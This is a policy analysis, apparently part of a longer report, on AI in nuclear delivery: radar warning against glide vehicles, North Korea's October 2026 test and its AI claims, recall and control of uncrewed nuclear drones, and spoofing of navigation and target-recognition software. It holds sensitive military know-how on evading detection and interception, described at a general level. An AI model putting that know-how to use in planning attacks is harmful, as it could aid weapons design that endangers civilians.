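The calculation assumes a radar at sea level near the target and a missile that flies straight towards it at a constant height and speed. Hills would shorten the distances. A defender can lengthen them by putting radars on aircraft or on ships closer to the launch site. A radar on an aircraft 10 kilometres up would detect the missile, flying at a height of 40 kilometres, from about 1,070 kilometres away instead of 710.

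A glide vehicle at 40 kilometres would give the defender about ten minutes less radar warning than a warhead at 500 kilometres, though satellites would still detect the launch. At 3 kilometres per second, a flight of 3,000 kilometres takes about 17 minutes. Leaders might hear of the launch in the first minute or two, but with the low path they would have only satellite evidence until four minutes before impact. They would lose most of the time in which a second kind of sensor could confirm the attack or expose a false alarm. Glide vehicles get very hot as they move through the air, and in 2024 the United States launched two prototype satellites to track that heat. If such satellites work in large numbers, they will make up for much of the lost radar warning.

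None of this loss comes from AI. A vehicle that follows a fixed course at an altitude of 40 kilometres stays below the horizon for just as long as one steered by learned software. Cruise missiles are an even clearer case, because Cold War designers made them fly low enough to escape early detection without learned software. At an altitude of 50 metres and a speed of 250 metres per second, a cruise missile comes into a ground-level radar's view when it is 25 kilometres away, less than two minutes before it arrives.

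### A path that the owner can't predict either

Preprogrammed manoeuvres already prevent reliable prediction, because the defender's radar operators don't know that the missile will, for example, turn left after six minutes. If the defender might learn the pattern from earlier tests, planners can vary it or have the missile select a route at random from a list. A random route could surprise the defender as much as a cleverly chosen one.

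With onboard AI, a missile could delay evasive turns, which slow it down, until it detected an interceptor or a radar. This might make evasion more successful, but the path would depend on what the sensors picked up and how the software interpreted it, so the missile's owner couldn't know the route in advance. Planners also couldn't check every response a learned system might make before launch, as they can with a list of preset routes. The owner would still know where the missile should end up if people had chosen the target, but not if the weapon were fully autonomous and chose the target itself.

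Missiles that chose their own flight paths would also matter to countries outside the war. American land-based missiles would have to fly over Russia to reach North Korea. If they carried ballistic warheads, Russian radars could calculate that the warheads would land beyond Russia, and Washington could tell Moscow in advance what to expect. If the missiles chose their own path, the radars could no longer predict with any confidence where they would land, and an American assurance about the route would be much less reliable. The United States has announced no such weapon. Still, onboard AI has a disadvantage here that preprogrammed manoeuvres don't, because a government that knows the route can at least choose to disclose it.

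### North Korea's test of 3 October 2026

North Korea has made the most direct public claim that AI helps a nuclear delivery vehicle avoid tracking. On 3 October 2026, it launched a missile from the Wonsan area on its east coast. Later that day Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister and a senior party official, called it an "intermediate-range strategic missile". State media then said the drill was for troops who operate a hypersonic weapon system, according to a Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune's *North Korea says Kim oversaw hypersonic missile drill* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kim oversees hypersonic missile launch, calls for bolstering war deterrent* (2026) reported that Kim Jong Un linked the launch to developing the country's "nuclear war deterrent".

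The three governments disagree about how far the missile flew. South Korea measured more than 700 kilometres. Japan estimated about 680 kilometres, with a peak altitude of about 90 kilometres. North Korea claimed 1,000 kilometres and gave coordinates for the impact point, which appear in a South Korean report, OhmyNews' *김정은, 극초음속 미사일 발사 참관* (2026). That point is about 1,000 kilometres from Wonsan, so North Korea's distance and coordinates are consistent with each other, but they don't show that the missile landed there.

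Kim Yo Jong used the disagreement to argue for the missile. She said that it flew on a "wave-like trajectory", descending and then climbing again, and that South Korea and Japan lost track of it after the first climb. iNews24's *北 김여정 "오늘 동해상 전략무기 발사훈련⋯한·일 탐지 제한"* (2026), another South Korean report, gives her reasoning most fully. She said that extending the line of the missile's descent gives a distance close to the one the enemy announced, which would mean that radar operators lost the missile as it came down and calculated the rest of its path as if it would keep falling. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *North Korea Says Enemy Loses Track of Its Missiles* (2026), she also said that this had happened four times and called blaming the curve of the Earth a "lame excuse".

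The curve of the Earth explains the difference in distance better than Kim Yo Jong allows. North Korea's claimed impact point is about 1,000 kilometres from South Korea's east coast, and at that distance a ground-level radar can't detect anything below roughly 80 kilometres. A missile that peaked at 90 kilometres would have spent most of the later part of its flight below that height. The Herald Economy's *북 '탐지제한·요격불가' 주장에 군 '한미 자산으로 가능' 반박* (2026) also attributes the difference to the Earth's curvature and other factors. This explanation is compatible with Kim's account of the missile's path, because the missile could have dropped below the radars' horizon and then pulled up and flown on, neither of which would need AI.

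The explanation fits Japan less well, since the claimed impact point is only a few hundred kilometres from Hokkaido. Japan has also measured longer flights at lower altitudes. Nation Thailand's *N. Korea fires ballistic missiles into Sea of Japan* (2026) gives Japan's figures for a launch on 4 January 2026 as a distance of 900 to 950 kilometres and a peak altitude of about 50 kilometres. For one of two missiles launched on 12 October, Japan reported a distance of more than 910 kilometres and a peak of about 70, according to The Pulse of NH's *North Korea test-fires suspected ballistic missiles, Japan says* (2026). The comparison is rough because the launch sites and directions differed, but it is possible that the missile of 3 October came down after about 700 kilometres and that North Korea exaggerated.

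North Korea also claimed 1,000 kilometres for the January launch, and the two sides' figures differed then too, though by less. KBS World's *N. Korea Says It Conducted Hypersonic Missile Launch Drill*, which summarises the official announcement, doesn't mention AI. A gap in the measured distance is therefore poor evidence that AI was steering the missile in October.

### The AI claim and the four flight modes

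Kim Yo Jong's statement mentions AI only briefly and doesn't say what it does. In the Korean text published by iNews24, she reminds readers of earlier announcements that North Korean missiles can change course at low altitude and that AI "has been introduced". The English version in The Korea Times' *NK leader's sister says intermediate-range strategic missile was launched during firing drill* (2026) calls the missile capable of changing course and says that AI "was introduced into it". Some reports combined the two claims. Aviation Week's *North Korea Claims 'AI-Enabled' Hypersonic Missile Capability* (2026) describes AI that alters the flight path at low altitude, and Outlook India (2026) goes further, describing an AI guidance system that makes changes in real time. Either description might be true, but Kim Yo Jong's published words don't establish it.

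North Korea's missile agency told Kim Jong Un that the missile had at least four flight modes, which could be "set" according to the purpose and the target. China Daily's *DPRK test-fires intermediate-range missile* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, describes them in much the same way. This most naturally means that people choose a mode before launch. The missile would then be harder for a defender to predict, but its owner would still know which kind of path it would follow. If AI helps planners choose or design the mode, it could be advisory AI. OhmyNews reports that a control screen in the official photographs seemed to show the missile descending and climbing again, but the screen may have shown a planned path rather than a measured one.

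South Korea's defence ministry replied on 4 October that South Korean and American defences could detect and intercept such a missile, according to iNews24's *국방부 "北 미사일, 한미 방어자산으로 탐지·요격 가능"* (2026). The ministry said it had watched the preparations, tracked the missile immediately after launch and identified the launch site. It did not say in this reply that it had tracked the missile to impact, which was the point in dispute. No one tried to intercept the missile, so the ministry's claim that defences could do so is also untested.

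Outsiders have confirmed neither the AI nor the low-altitude change of course. World Journal's *北韓再射飛彈 稱會變軌難攔阻* (2026), a Chinese-language report, notes that Kim Yo Jong offered no way to verify either. The Times of Israel's *North Korea says it tested intermediate-range, AI-assisted ballistic missile* says the same of her tracking claim, and adds that she told her adversaries to acknowledge the missile's speed but did not state it. *Hiperszonikus rakétával kísérletezett Észak-Korea, a mesterséges intelligenciát is bevetették* (2026), from the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, reports that Seoul does not consider the approach unusual and thinks it is too early for reliable conclusions about the weapon's potential.

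Experts who spoke to the South Korean press think the missile may have been the Hwasong-16Na, a solid-fuelled missile with a hypersonic warhead. South Korea's military did not rule out that North Korea had fired a longer-range missile over a shorter distance. OhmyNews suggests the launch may have been meant to test manoeuvres, which would be a reasonable use of such a launch. The manoeuvre is the most plausible part of North Korea's account.

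In May 2026, North Korea said it had tested its latest missiles with AI. In September, Kim Jong Un called for a higher "level of artificial intelligence" in weapons. In October, the country announced a test of the Zam-2.0 torpedo, which state media said uses AI to detect targets and guide itself (UNN, *North Korea announced the testing of an AI-based torpedo system*, 2026, based on AFP). This is a sensible use of learned software, and Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University in South Korea, told AFP that AI might help distinguish real targets from decoys. State media did not describe the torpedo as nuclear. Together, the announcements are good evidence that North Korea wants AI in its weapons and wants others to know it, but weak evidence that any nuclear-capable missile has it.

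Boulanin's point that mere belief in a technology can be destabilising applies here too. If South Korea or the United States believed its defences no longer worked, it might rely more on destroying North Korean missiles before launch. Seoul's confident reply may partly be meant to prevent that belief at home and in Pyongyang.

### Evasion and second strike

The argument that evasive weapons are stabilising starts from the threat missile defence poses to a small nuclear arsenal. A country with such an arsenal worries that an adversary could destroy most of its missiles in a surprise attack and then shoot down the few that survive. The defences would only have to stop a small, disorganised retaliation, not a full attack.

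Suppose a first strike destroys 45 of a country's 50 missiles, and the attacker can fire four interceptors at each of the five survivors. If each interceptor has an independent 50 per cent chance of a hit, the attacker has about a 72 per cent chance of stopping all five missiles. If evasive flight reduces each interceptor's chance to 20 per cent, the attacker's chance of stopping all five falls to about 7 per cent. These numbers are invented, and many leaders would be deterred by much less than the original 28 per cent risk of losing a city. But a government that fears for its survival may not want to rely on its enemy's caution. If evasion makes retaliation nearly certain, it removes a reason for the enemy to strike first and makes the government less anxious to launch its own missiles at the first warning.

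The same reasoning could lead a state to accept more risk in its own software. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green forecast that nuclear systems would stay rule-based, but they made an exception for states afraid of losing their second strike. They thought these states would be more willing to adopt autonomous systems that a more secure state would reject as too dangerous. A government might accept a 5 per cent chance that the software fails if it thinks its missiles won't get through without the software, but a government with hundreds of missiles on submarines would gain almost nothing by taking that risk.

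Governments also give missile defence as their motive in public. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet defences. When Putin announced Russia's new delivery systems in 2018, he presented them as an answer to the American defences that followed. President Donald Trump's January 2025 order for a much larger missile defence system, later called Golden Dome, gives Russia and China more reason to plan for evasion. Planned defences matter as much as existing interceptors, because a missile designed today may have to face the defences of the 2040s.

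A state can also get past defences without onboard AI, by building more missiles, using decoys, flying low or programming turns in advance. The need for evasion therefore justifies onboard AI only if learned software evades much better than these methods, and there is little public evidence that it does. Evasion also helps a state strike first as much as it helps one retaliate. A missile that gives four minutes of radar warning is useful against a command centre or an airfield at the start of a war, and an adversary can't tell from the missile whether its owner plans to strike first or only to retaliate.

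### Assuming the worst

Hruby and Miller worry, however, that an unpredictable weapon makes an adversary more likely to assume the worst. In the earlier example, a vehicle four minutes away could land anywhere in a strip nearly 300 kilometres wide, which may contain an ordinary airfield, the capital and a nuclear base. If the vehicle followed a ballistic path, the officers who have to advise the president might be able to tell within minutes that the airfield was the target. If it could manoeuvre, they would find it hard to rule out the capital.

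The Japanese and North Korean accounts of where the missile landed in the 3 October test differ by roughly 300 kilometres, even though it was a single missile that nearby countries were watching closely. The launch came three days after Seoul had demanded an apology for a landmine blast that wounded three South Korean soldiers in September. Nobody seems to have mistaken the launch for an attack, but the same uncertainty would be much more dangerous in a worse crisis, with several missiles heading towards Japan or South Korea.

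Uncertainty about the target doesn't always push leaders to respond at once, though. Satellites can still count the launches, and a state with submarines at sea knows that one missile, or even ten, can't destroy its ability to retaliate, so it can wait to see where they land. Leaders are most tempted to assume the worst when an attack could destroy their whole nuclear force. A false warning from an advisory system would also be most dangerous for a state in that position.

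Most of the uncertainty about where a missile will land comes from its ability to manoeuvre, with or without AI. Onboard AI would add to this uncertainty if it allowed the vehicle to loiter or pick a new target, because the possible impact points could then span several countries. Onboard AI would also weaken the usual remedy. A leader who wants to stop a limited strike from turning into a nuclear war might telephone the other side and say where the missile is going, but the leader wouldn't know this if the AI selected the target.

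### Large attacks already get through

One objection to both arguments is that big nuclear powers don't need evasive missiles to get through defences. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against intercontinental missiles. If Russia had 1,000 warheads ready and lost 900 of them in a first strike, 56 of the remaining 100 would arrive even if every interceptor destroyed one. Evasion would increase that number, but any American president would already find 56 nuclear explosions unacceptable.

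For Russia and the United States, this objection is strong at present. Their second strikes are already secure, so onboard AI would do little to protect them further, and the stabilising argument gives them little reason to accept the risks. The objection also weakens the fear that evasive weapons would suddenly make a disarming attack possible, because hidden submarines and mobile launchers, rather than defences, prevent one. It does less to weaken the worst-case argument. Leaders facing a small attack, or a conventional attack with missiles that might be nuclear, would still want to know where the missiles were going, even though a large attack would succeed.

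North Korea, by contrast, has only a few dozen warheads and can't be sure of overwhelming American defences after losing most of its force, so better evasion could make a real difference to its second strike. It also has the most reason to assume the worst about incoming missiles, and its neighbours have only minutes to interpret a launch. China's force is much larger and still growing, but China could move closer to North Korea's position if American defences expanded faster than its arsenal.

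## Human command after launch and on uncrewed patrol

The people who command nuclear weapons need them to work whenever a legitimate leader orders their use, and never otherwise. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, because measures that serve one requirement often undermine the other. A coded lock that stops a rogue officer from using a warhead also stops a loyal officer whose code never arrives because the enemy has destroyed the transmitter. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) explain that each nuclear-armed state strikes a slightly different balance and shifts it over time.

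### What crews, codes and locks do

Lewis and Tertrais separate the authority to use nuclear weapons from the ability to use them. In most states the authority belongs to one leader or a small group, who can't physically launch anything, while the crews who can are much further down and have no right to act on their own. Almost every nuclear state says it divides the ability with some kind of two-person rule. Two officers may have to make a movement at the same moment or enter separate halves of a code. A state can also send separate orders down two chains of command, one for the launchers and one for the warheads.

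An authentication code proves that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, while an enabling code unlocks the missile or the warhead. Neither code checks whether the order makes sense, though crews can do so to a limited extent. At least one American submarine captain has indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order arrived in peacetime. But Lewis and Tertrais don't expect much resistance in a crisis, when crews might carry out even an irrational order.

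A crisis also pushes governments towards "always". Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, links vulnerable command systems to the risky steps states may take to protect their arsenals. One possible step is pre-delegation, in which leaders give subordinates permission in advance. According to a chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders would much prefer to avoid this, because they authorise military action without knowing exactly when or how it will happen. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses a declared red line.

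### What each carrier allows after the order

Nobody can recall or retarget a ballistic missile after launch, and it carries no self-destruct device to abort a mistaken attack, as the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) points out. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes, so a leader who learned two minutes after launch that the attack warning had been false would have about 28 minutes to telephone the target country but could not stop the missile.

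A launch can therefore be cancelled only before the engines ignite. Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* considers what would have happened if an intruder had sent a launch command to 50 American missiles while their crews were cut off. The missiles would have waited about half an hour for the crews to cancel the command, then launched because nobody could cancel it.

A crewed bomber takes hours to reach its target, and commanders can order it back until the crew release the weapon. During the Cold War, American bomber crews flew to a set point and turned around unless they received a coded order to continue, so a broken radio would have prevented an attack. But commanders can't recall a bomb or cruise missile after its release unless it has a communications link. They can also recall a missile submarine, but not the missiles it has fired.

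| Carrier | Has a leader ordered an attack when it departs? | Can commanders stop it afterwards? | Who can act if contact fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Crewed bomber | Not necessarily | Yes, until the crew release the weapon | The crew |
| Crewed missile submarine | No | Yes, until the crew fire | The crew |
| Long-range torpedo sent to a preset target | Yes | Only if it has a working link | Nobody |
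| Uncrewed platform on patrol | No | Only if it has a working link | Nobody |

### AI in flight and armed patrols

People who claim that onboard AI is more destabilising than advisory AI tend to treat two situations as one. In the first, which can be called in-flight AI, the AI acts only in the minutes or hours after a leader has ordered a launch. In the second, an armed patrol, an uncrewed platform carries a nuclear weapon for days or weeks before anyone orders an attack. The difference matters because, as Depp and Scharre (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, people who launch a nuclear missile have decided to carry out a strike, but people who send out a drone that can return may not have.

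*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) similarly distinguishes launch platforms, which have historically had people on board, from delivery vehicles, which are not expected to return. A delivery vehicle that can loiter while it waits for permission to strike belongs partly in both groups. Poseidon would be one if Russia left it waiting at sea.

In-flight AI takes little control from commanders if people have chosen the target, since commanders already had no control over a missile in flight. The length of the journey may matter more. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Poseidon, at its reported top speed of 70 knots, would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from Bear Island in the Arctic. If the two governments agreed on a ceasefire a day after launch, the nuclear weapon would still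 be on its way. Even a launch from near Bermuda would leave more than ten hours in which Russian leaders might want to recall it. The vehicle's speed causes this problem, although onboard AI could make such a long journey more practical.

An armed drone on patrol creates command problems before leaders have decided to go to war, so it should be compared with a missile in its silo or a crewed bomber. A ballistic missile spends half an hour in flight but many years in a silo, where crews and guards can reach it. The drone has nobody nearby who could disconnect a faulty part or refuse a strange instruction.

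Horowitz and colleagues write that policymakers who sent out such a platform would have "effectively delegated the decision to start nuclear war" to communications links and onboard automation. That claim is too strong for a drone whose warhead stays locked until people send a code, because a fault would be more likely to lose the weapon than to detonate it. But the code would be nearly the only protection on the drone, while a crewed bomber has several others.

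These problems come mainly from the lack of a crew. A nuclear-armed drone flown by radio from the ground would have most of them even without AI. Boulanin notes that autonomy isn't essential for uncrewed aircraft, though it is under water, where remote operation is impossible. AI is still relevant because it would take over when the link fails, and because a government might be more willing to deploy a vehicle that can operate alone.

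### Why a state might want an uncrewed nuclear platform

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also make a case in favour, based mostly on endurance. Pilots of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours. A drone that could refuel in the air might stay up for several days, until it ran short of lubricants or something broke. Boulanin mentions a solar-powered Airbus drone that stayed in the air for 26 days in 2018, but it was far too light to carry a nuclear weapon.

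A state that always has armed drones in the air has less reason to fear that a surprise attack would destroy its whole arsenal on the ground. It can also keep drones near possible targets for longer than it could keep crews there, either to strike sooner or to show resolve. Leaders can recall drones after launch, which they cannot do with ballistic missiles, and Boulanin considers this useful in a crisis. A president under pressure to act could send up drones, then use the extra time to find out what is happening.

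Some poorer nuclear states might also see drones as a cheaper, longer-range alternative to bombers, though cheap drones would be easier to shoot down. Horowitz and colleagues add that a ruler who fears a coup might automate the nuclear force so that a few trusted people could control it. Such a ruler wants safeguards against unauthorized use partly to protect himself from his own officers, and he would like to remove the risk of a bomber crew having a nuclear weapon.

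Horowitz writes in his chapter of the volume Boulanin edited that insecure states are the most likely to adopt uncrewed nuclear delivery systems, as with other risky uses of autonomy. The commander of Russia's long-range bombers said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. The US Air Force was much more skeptical. In a 2013 report on remotely piloted aircraft, it wrote that nuclear strike might not be technically feasible without new safeguards, and that it might not consider the mission even with them. American officers have since said they want a crew on board the B-21 for nuclear missions.

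Endurance is a weaker argument for drones if a state already has missile submarines at sea, because they provide a hidden, crewed reserve. Crewed bombers can also signal resolve and turn back, and a state can keep some in the air continuously by rotating the crews, as the United States did in the 1960s. Drones would make continuous patrol cheaper and less tiring. The argument is stronger for a state with few submarines and vulnerable airfields, but such a state may also struggle to build a drone that survives near a well-defended enemy.

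### When contact fails

People can control an uncrewed vehicle only through its communications link, which is least reliable under water. Seawater conducts electricity, so radio waves fade quickly in it. A wave falls to about 37 per cent of its strength over a distance called the skin depth, which in seawater is roughly 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz. At 20,000 hertz, a frequency in the range navies use to reach submarines, the skin depth is less than 2 metres. At 76 hertz, which the US Navy used until 2004, it is about 29 metres.

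At Poseidon's reported maximum depth of 1,000 metres, even the 76-hertz signal would have passed through some 35 skin depths and weakened by a factor of about 10¹⁵. To receive it, the vehicle would have to rise or trail an antenna near the surface, which would make the vehicle easier for an enemy to find. Signals at such low frequencies carry very little information and need enormous antennas on land to transmit them, so a submerged vehicle could perhaps receive a short order but couldn't reply in the same way. A commander who ordered it to return might not know for days whether it had turned back.

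Crewed submarines have the same trouble with seawater, and navies deal with it by relying on their crews. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander first has to establish that this has happened, for instance by trying other channels and listening for ordinary broadcasts. Software could follow a similar checklist, but someone would have to foresee every way the evidence could mislead.

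An aircraft has a better link in peacetime but may lose it in war. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist who contributed to Boulanin's volume, writes that satellite links are fairly easy to disrupt because the satellite is much further away than a local jammer. Attacks on satellites are also likely in the opening stages of a nuclear exchange. Bronk concludes that combat drones for such a war must be able to find and attack targets without real-time control. Designers could still leave weapon release to a person whenever the link works, but a nuclear-armed drone would be most likely to lose its link in the war the state built it for.

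Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the vehicle will do when it loses contact. It could fly home, which satisfies the "never" requirement. But an enemy who knew about this rule could force nuclear-armed drones off patrol by jamming them, and their base might be destroyed before they returned. If the vehicle disabled or sank itself instead, the enemy would gain the same advantage, and a warhead would be left on the ground or the seabed. Staying on patrol gives commanders time to restore the link, but nobody controls the weapon until they do.

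The vehicle could also attack if it loses contact. This meets the "always" requirement, and jamming would not prevent the attack, but it would amount to automated launch, and a broken antenna could start a nuclear war. Even Perimeter, by the usual account, leaves the final step to duty officers. None of these rules meets both requirements. Horowitz and colleagues accept that encryption and an automatic return home would help, but say that these measures can't always guarantee control.

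### A recall link that an enemy could use

Test missiles usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile strays. The US Air Force's Strategic Air Command refused to put such devices on operational missiles. According to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, a company web page that quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, the command worried that the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, who led the command from 1957 to 1964, feared that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let enemy agents turn the weapons into duds.

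The worry is serious because an enemy who learned to send a false destruct signal might stop a whole retaliation, whereas interceptors have to hit missiles one at a time. Separate codes for each missile would reduce that danger. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting unauthorized launches of nuclear-armed ballistic missiles through postlaunch destruction*, argued that a country could secure a destruct system against interference by another state, and that the system would add a safeguard against accidental or unauthorised launches. His proposal has had little visible effect on the American force.

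The result is a force that can be launched in several ways but cannot be stopped after launch. The physicist Frank von Hippel has complained that the United States has no system for dealing with a mistaken or unauthorised launch. A reply published by the Arms Control Association objects that he gives no evidence for this, but agrees that any of five launch control centres or an aircraft can launch the land-based missiles once a proper order comes. Von Hippel seems to be right at least about the period after launch. In a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow promised to make every effort to destroy or render harmless a weapon involved in an accident that risked nuclear war, but American missiles carry nothing that would let Washington do either in flight.

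The dilemma over communication links is worse for an armed drone on patrol. A ballistic missile can do without a link because its flight is short and it is launched on a definite order. A patrolling drone needs one, at least to receive the decision on whether to attack, and an enemy has weeks to look for flaws in the link. Removing it would give an intruder one less way in but would also make it impossible to recall the drone.

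In his chapter in Boulanin's volume, Horowitz suggests that a preprogrammed vehicle might be immune to interference with its communications, which could appeal to a state that fears hacking in a crisis. In a later paper, he, Scharre and Velez-Green show that this isn't enough, because someone could plant malicious software through ground crews' maintenance equipment, and nobody on board could then cut power to the affected system. The worst possibility they consider is "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party takes over one country's weapon and uses it against another, though they think this is less likely. An intruder would also have to get past the lock on the warhead. A hijacked drone that crashed or flew towards a foreign capital is easier to imagine than one that carried out a nuclear attack, but it could still be very dangerous.

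A link could also be designed to transmit only orders to return or disarm. An intruder couldn't use it to start an attack, but the owner would need a separate, equally secure way to order one.

### Losing a drone, or meeting one

Militaries have lost control of drones before. In 2011 an RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone, came down in Iran, and accounts of the cause differ. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green describe a crash, while Bronk says that Iran took over the command link. Depp and Scharre report that in 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from southern Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact.

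A crew doesn't prevent every loss. In 1968 an American bomber with four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and contaminated the area with plutonium. The United States then kept its nuclear-armed bombers on the ground. Long patrols make an accident more likely, and uncrewed platforms would make long patrols attractive again. To use invented figures, if a state keeps ten drones in the air all year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being lost on any given day, the chance of losing at least one that year is about 31 per cent. A failure rate that sounds tiny for one flight can therefore be unacceptable for a permanent patrol.

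Whoever recovered the wreck probably could not detonate the weapon quickly, because of its locks, but they would still have nuclear material and perhaps the design of the warhead and the drone. The drone's owner might be tempted to bomb the crash site, which could be in a country uninvolved in the dispute.

Other states might also be more willing to shoot down an uncrewed aircraft. Bronk asks whether such incidents would become more likely but slightly less escalatory. His suggestion fits what happened in 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But that drone was unarmed, and a government might see the destruction of a nuclear-armed drone as the start of an attack on its nuclear force. If the same model also flew conventional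 missions, the other side might not know which kind it had shot down.

Fighter pilots can radio a crewed bomber and watch how its crew respond. A drone circling near a border is harder to interpret. Its owner may have sent it as a warning or to be in position for a strike, or it may have strayed because of a fault. A patrol works as a signal only if the other side believes that people chose its movements. Even a return home could mislead, because the adversary might assume that leaders had decided to de-escalate when the drone had turned back after losing its link.

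The owner could telephone its rival to explain, but if it had lost contact with the weapon, it would have to say that it no longer controlled a nuclear weapon heading towards that rival and that it meant no harm. This might be true, but it would be very hard to believe in a crisis. An armed underwater patrol sends no signal while it stays hidden. If another navy found the vehicle near its coast, there would be nobody on board to question.

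### Responsibility for a changed route or target

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that AI would remain subordinate to human "authority and accountability", as Shanahan reports. This principle is easiest to apply to advisory AI, where a person accepts or rejects the advice and answers for the choice. It also applies to a missile with a preset target, even if the missile steers itself, because planners chose the target and a leader ordered the attack.

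Suppose a leader orders an attack on a naval base and the onboard software, many hours into the journey, selects a ship in a neighbouring country's port. Other states would hold the attacker's government responsible, whatever the software did. Responsibility within that government is less clear. The leader didn't choose the ship, the crew obeyed a valid order, and the engineers may have known nothing about the mission. The officials who approved the software for service probably come closest to being responsible, but they would have approved a method of choosing targets, not this target. A government could make responsibility clearer by naming a responsible commander in advance and limiting the software to targets that leaders had approved.

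A changed route usually matters less than a changed target, but it could take the weapon through a neutral country or close to another nuclear power. Today's codes verify that a launch order is genuine, but they don't verify choices the software makes later, such as a new route or target. Shanahan notes that the US definition of directing nuclear forces covers terminating, destroying and disabling weapons as well as using them. Commanders can do none of these things if a vehicle is out of contact.

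Uncertain responsibility could also make it harder to stop a war. A government whose weapon had hit the wrong country would want to blame an error by the machine. The victim couldn't check this claim quickly, and a government that had attacked deliberately would have good reason to make the same claim. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a weapon able to select its own target might escalate a conflict or strike a third country by mistake, but in 2019 they found no evidence that Poseidon could select its own target.

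### Leaders have accepted unrecallable missiles for decades

A sceptic might say that none of this is new, because nuclear states have kept missiles ready for launch since the Cold War, and nobody can recall those missiles once they are fired. If leaders accept them, it seems odd to object to a weapon because it would fly without human contact.

This objection to the fear of in-flight AI is strong, at least if people choose the target and the flight is short. A slower weapon with a secure recall link would give commanders more control than a ballistic missile does. Some experts have proposed limits on fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall, but the lack of recall alone doesn't distinguish these weapons from missiles that states already have.

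States' long acceptance of missiles that can't be recalled is weaker evidence that doing without recall is safe. No state is known to have launched a nuclear missile by mistake, so the record shows that the controls before launch have held. It can't show how useful a recall system would have been if those controls had failed.

Patrols by nuclear-armed drones would weaken those earlier controls. Depp and Scharre conclude that the only way to keep nuclear weapons securely under human control is for people to have direct, physical control of them until the decision to strike. A coded lock could also keep that decision with people, even from thousands of kilometres away, which addresses the fear that a drone would start a nuclear war on its own. But a lock doesn't stop the drone from crashing in another country or alarming an adversary, and it could prevent retaliation if the enemy had cut the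 communications link.

How closely Poseidon compares with a ballistic missile depends on how Russia intends to use it. If a submarine launches it at a chosen port after an order from Moscow, the two are mostly alike, except that leaders have two days in which they may change their minds. If it waits on the seabed for a signal, it is a nuclear weapon outside anyone's physical control in peacetime, which has never been true of a ballistic missile.

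## Errors, spoofing and the limits of testing

A coded lock can keep a nuclear weapon from detonating before leaders order its use. After that order, the lock can't correct software that has miscalculated the missile's position or misidentified its target, and nobody reviews the software's output before the missile acts on it. The danger depends on how often the software would make a serious mistake and whether anyone could find that out before a war.

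### Conditions the software has never met

Learned software is brittle and could fail in a nuclear war, when conditions may differ from those it was trained on. If engineers trained a program to recognise a stretch of coast only on peacetime radar images, the weapon might arrive after earlier explosions had flattened the buildings the program relied on. The program would still match the scene to the closest thing it had learned, and it might report a wrong position with high confidence. Finding the cause afterwards would also be hard. In Boulanin's volume, Frank Sauer calls machine learning essentially a black box that is impossible to debug.

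AI has improved a great deal since Hruby and Miller described its weaknesses in 2021, and by 2024 it could fly a fighter in mock combat. Those flights are good evidence of how AI performs in conditions its developers had prepared for, but weaker evidence about rare failures, because a pilot on board could take over and the developers could correct faults between flights. A nuclear missile would fly only once in real wartime conditions, with no chance to correct its faults afterwards.

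A long-range missile test is expensive and alarms other countries, so even a large programme runs only a few a year, and most of the training data would have to come from simulation. Hruby and Miller give the example of data on a new missile's heat signature at launch, which engineers can supplement with physical models of how its fuel burns. This works less well for hypersonic glide vehicles. Software trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator overestimated how sharply a glide vehicle could turn, the software might command turns that the real vehicle couldn't complete. Test flights would expose the error only if they included such a turn.

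SIPRI adds that some models keep adjusting their parameters after deployment. The version that flies would then differ from the one engineers tested. Designers of a nuclear weapon would almost certainly freeze the parameters, but the software then couldn't adapt to anything new.

### False signals and tampering

An enemy might also cause a failure deliberately. When an enemy jams a satellite receiver, the weapon's software can detect the loss and rely on its inertial sensors. A false signal is worse, because the receiver reports a wrong position that looks valid. Hruby and Miller note that false GPS coordinates can change a drone's flight path. Encryption makes military signals harder to fake, and a weapon can reject a position that differs too much from its inertial estimate.

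This weakness comes from satellite navigation, and a fixed-rule autopilot would have it too. Learned software might reduce it. A program that recognised the ground below would give the weapon a second way to determine its position, so a false satellite signal alone would be less likely to send it off course.

Software that recognises targets can be deceived. Hruby and Miller describe changes to an image that are too small for a person to see but make a classifier put it in the wrong category. Such demonstrations typically use digital pictures, and deceiving a sensor on a fast missile would be much harder because it sees the target from a changing angle and distance. But armies have long used decoys, and if no person checks the target, a decoy only has to deceive the software.

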